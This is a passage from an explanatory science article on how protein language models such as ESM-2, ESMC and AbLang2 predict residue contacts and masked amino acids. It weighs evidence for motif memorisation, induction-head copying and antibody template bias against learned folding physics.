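So ESM-2 learned a great deal from masked prediction alone about which parts of a protein touch, but not necessarily the physics of folding. The linear model uses only which positions vary together among related proteins, and it still reaches 0.67. Zhang and colleagues compared the individual links in the two models and found that agreement increased with ESM-2's size, up to about 150 million parameters. The test proteins also came from families with more than 1,000 related sequences each on file.

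The training method seems to matter too. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, adapted the Jacobian to use a model's internal representations, so it also works on other kinds of model. On 200 of the same proteins, the adapted method's precision was 0.73 for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and 0.06 for ProGen2-xlarge, a left-to-right model about ten times as large. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that seeing both sides of a gap caused the difference.

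### How much of the protein does the model need?

To predict a contact, ESM-2 should need evidence from across the protein if it recognises whole families, but only the amino acids around the contact if it recognises pairs of motifs. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of 11-amino-acid segments with many predicted contacts between them and hid the rest of the protein. They then revealed the amino acids flanking the two segments on their outer sides, a few at a time. For comparison, they revealed the same number of amino acids at random places.

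With $a_{ij}$ for the contact probability when the whole protein is visible and $b_{ij}$ for the probability when only part of it is, they measured

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}$$

and counted a contact as recovered above 0.5. If every probability drops to half its original value, for example, recovery is exactly 0.5. This compares the model with its own full prediction, not with the measured structure. For speed, the probabilities came from the contact head.

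| Distance between the segments' centres | Pairs of segments | Flanking residues on each side when half had recovered | Recovered pairs with a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 residues | 4,022 | about 16 | 82% |
| 50 to 100 residues | 1,273 | 22 | 76% |
| More than 100 residues | 304 | 30 | 64% |

For the closest pairs, revealing 16 residues on each side made only 54 visible, in proteins 200 to 600 residues long. For these pairs, revealing flanking residues was about three times as effective as revealing random ones. For the others, it was about 2.5 times as effective.

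The last column counts the pairs whose recovery rose by more than 0.5 when the flanks grew by one residue. In a starch-binding protein from a gut bacterium, the model predicted no contact between two helices nearly 200 positions apart when given 13 flanking residues on each side, but fully recovered the contact when given 14. One more residue would probably not change the physics of the two helices so much, but it might well give the model enough sequence to match a stored pattern.

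The jump doesn't show how large the stored pattern is, though. An unbroken stretch of a few dozen residues may be enough to identify a whole family, just as a line from a famous speech identifies it better than the same number of words picked at random. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. ESM-2 sometimes predicted contacts in hidden parts of the protein, which suggests that the stored pattern covered more than the visible motifs. The experiment does show that ESM-2 can predict contacts from only part of a protein. To test whether it stores motif pairs or whole families, researchers could move two motifs that touch into an unrelated protein and check whether the model still predicts the contact.

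Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much storage each explanation requires. There are about 20,000 known families, and they assumed proteins of 256 residues. Storing a number for every pair of positions and every pair of amino acids would take

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{256 \times 255}{2} \times 20^2 \approx 261 \text{ billion}$$

parameters, far more than ESM-2 has. If each position has only four contacts worth storing, the figure falls to about 4 billion, close to the size at which ESM-2 stopped improving much. Sharing motifs between families would reduce it further.

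The match may be a coincidence. A model that stored only the contacts of each family would need the same 4 billion, so the estimate isn't evidence for motifs over families. Newer models also seem to keep improving beyond that size. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, trained ESMC, a successor to ESM-2, on about 2.8 billion sequences. *A world model of protein biology*, the description published with its code, reports that ESMC captures long-range structure better than ESM-2 as the models grow.

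### Filling a gap by copying

A model can fill some blanks without using physics or stored motifs, because the answer appears elsewhere in the same protein. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, often because it was duplicated during evolution. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) hid one amino acid in one of the two copies and tested whether ESMC and a related model, ESM-3, could restore it.

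| Type of sequence | ESM-3 | ESMC |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters containing two identical segments | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Natural proteins with two identical segments | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Natural proteins with two similar segments | 79.0% | 79.7% |

The first row shows most clearly that a model can reach a low loss without using any biology. The sequences were random, so no evolutionary pattern could have helped, and guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

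To trace how ESM-3 did this, Pomerants and colleagues then changed the other copy and measured which parts of the network passed the change on to the prediction. Early layers encode relative positions and which amino acids are chemically similar. In the middle layers, components called induction heads find the residue in the other copy that lines up with the gap and copy it. Left-to-right language models have induction heads too, but the protein models also encode some information about which amino acids commonly replace each other, which helps them line up two segments whose sequences have diverged.

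For the similar segments, Pomerants and colleagues hid only residues that were the same in both copies, so copying always gave the right answer. The 79% therefore measures how well the models find the right place to copy from. It doesn't show whether they can detect when the two copies should differ and copying would fail.

### Antibodies and their inherited templates

A model can fill in blanks even more easily in antibodies, the immune proteins that bind to a particular target. Immune cells build them by shuffling and then mutating a few hundred inherited gene segments, called germline segments. Most of the finished antibody stays close to the inherited template, with the mutations concentrated in the small regions that touch the target.

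McCarter, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to make the most of your masked language model* that a model can therefore restore most hidden amino acids by filling in the template. Such a model gives a low probability to the mutations that make an antibody bind to its target.

They looked for this in AbLang2, a model trained on antibodies, and compared it with ESM-2, a model trained on proteins in general. Two of their test antibodies came with an inferred ancestor, a reconstruction of the sequence before it mutated. The table gives perplexity based on the pseudo-log-likelihood, where 1 means complete certainty, and how many times more probability the models gave the original amino acid than a typical replacement.

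| Sequence | AbLang2 perplexity | ESM-2 perplexity | AbLang2, typical replacement | ESM-2, typical replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAb114 | 1.95 | 3.97 | 1,142 times | 75 times |
| Its inferred ancestor | 1.26 | 2.86 | 6,837 times | 175 times |
| MEDI8852 | 1.76 | 3.72 | 1,420 times | 87 times |
| Its inferred ancestor | 1.16 | 3.65 | 8,668 times | 94 times |

AbLang2 predicts every amino acid in the ancestors with near certainty and gives almost any change a very low probability. McCarter and colleagues conclude that it has memorised the templates. This differs from memorising a single training text verbatim, because each template recurs with small variations in a huge number of antibodies. AbLang2's developers had tried to reduce this bias towards the templates. Sapiens, a much smaller antibody model, also had low perplexity on the two ancestors, at 1.26 and 1.21.

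Favouring the template is reasonable as a prediction, like expecting "Lumpur" after "Kuala". It becomes a problem when researchers use the model's probabilities to judge which antibodies will work.

McCarter and colleagues tested this in a simulation with trastuzumab, a cancer drug. They searched for variants with six changes in one binding region that were most probable under each model. A separate classifier, trained on about 367,000 labelled variants, predicted that 98% of ESM-2's variants would bind to the target, but only 26% of AbLang2's. In laboratory tests on a different antibody, though, ESM-2 and AbLang2 had the highest success rates of the models used without extra guidance, so template bias evidently doesn't make AbLang2 useless for design.

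A different mask schedule might reduce the bias. According to *Learning Task-Specific Antibody Representations via Function-Aware Masking* (2026), the positions that matter for an antibody's function make up a small share of its sequence, but training has usually hidden positions uniformly at random. Hiding the functional positions more often would resemble PMI-masking in text. It is still unclear how far the benefits of careful mask placement carry over from text to proteins.

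### Proteins unlike the training data

If protein models rely on familiar motifs, they should do worse on proteins with unfamiliar ones. In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to each layer of ESM-2 to predict hidden amino acids in sequences recovered from DNA in environmental samples. These sequences shared less than 30% of their amino acids with any protein in UniProt, the main public database. They also fitted probes for familiar proteins.

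The loss was about the same for both groups in the early layers, but it fell much faster for the familiar proteins in the deeper layers. The early layers may therefore contain patterns that apply to proteins in general, while much of what the deeper layers add depends on having seen similar sequences. But the familiar proteins all had known structures, and the environmental sequences may differ from them in ways other than familiarity.

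Probes predicted the activity of one group of artificial enzymes about as well as that of their natural counterparts, but did poorly on another group, whichever layer of the model they used. Joeres and colleagues found no single explanation in terms of memorisation or generalisation.

Contact prediction is also less accurate on unfamiliar proteins. Thorstenson repeated the Jacobian test on 29 proteins whose structures became public after ESM-2's training data was collected and that had no close match in the sequence database. Precision for the 650-million-parameter model fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The new proteins were also harder, and the definition of a contact differed slightly, so the 36-point drop is an upper limit on the effect of familiarity. Even 0.37 is far above chance, because only a few per cent of residue pairs far apart in the sequence touch. Averaging ten of ESM-2's attention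 maps, chosen using ten other proteins, raised precision to 0.46, so the Jacobian had missed some of what the model represents.

*Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* isolates the effect of overlap better, with a controlled experiment on models that had the same architecture and computing budget and differed only in how much their pretraining data overlapped with the test proteins. More overlap made the models considerably better at finding known functional units in those proteins. Training loss and validation perplexity hardly changed, so a researcher could not have told from either that the test scores were inflated.

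### Is motif lookup a shortcut?

A shortcut does harm when the surface pattern fails to predict the intended property, which doesn't happen for most natural proteins. Motifs vary together because they touch, and physics determines which ones touch, so a model that stores these statistics has learned something true about proteins. A biologist who wants the contacts of an ordinary bacterial enzyme has little reason to care whether the model calculated them or looked them up.

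Biohub makes the stronger claim that its model, ESMC, has learned the rules of folding by training on natural protein sequences. Its evidence is that ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC, designed proteins that bound to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of the compact designs bound their targets, as did 15% to 29% of the antibody-based designs. The successful designs had very little similarity to sequences in public databases.

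This is good evidence against the idea that these models can only retrieve whole proteins or families. It is much weaker evidence against motif lookup, because a new protein can combine familiar motifs in an unfamiliar way. A model that had stored which motifs fit together would be good at finding such combinations. In addition, ESMFold2 is a structure predictor, so its designs don't show what masked prediction achieved by itself.

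ESM-2's representations include physical properties that affect predicted structures. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, altered features inside the model without changing the sequence, and made ESMFold predict a structure with more of its surface exposed to water. This is causal evidence that the features affect the prediction, which a probe couldn't provide. But a model can represent exposure to water without working out whether a protein could survive it, which is what the predictions for the spliced variants got wrong.

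Motif lookup can fail when familiar motifs appear in surroundings that no longer support the fold, as in the spliced variants, where the model predicts contacts that probably don't exist. It can also fail when the motifs are new, so the model misses real contacts in proteins from poorly documented families, even though the physics is the same. Zhang and colleagues found that ESM-2 also does badly on proteins with more than one stable shape, and they suggest that compressing many families into shared motifs loses the differences within a family.

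The spliced variants are the closest match to the minimal pairs used for text, because most of the sequence stays the same while the physical outcome probably changes. Measuring those 18 proteins in the laboratory would show whether the outcome does change.
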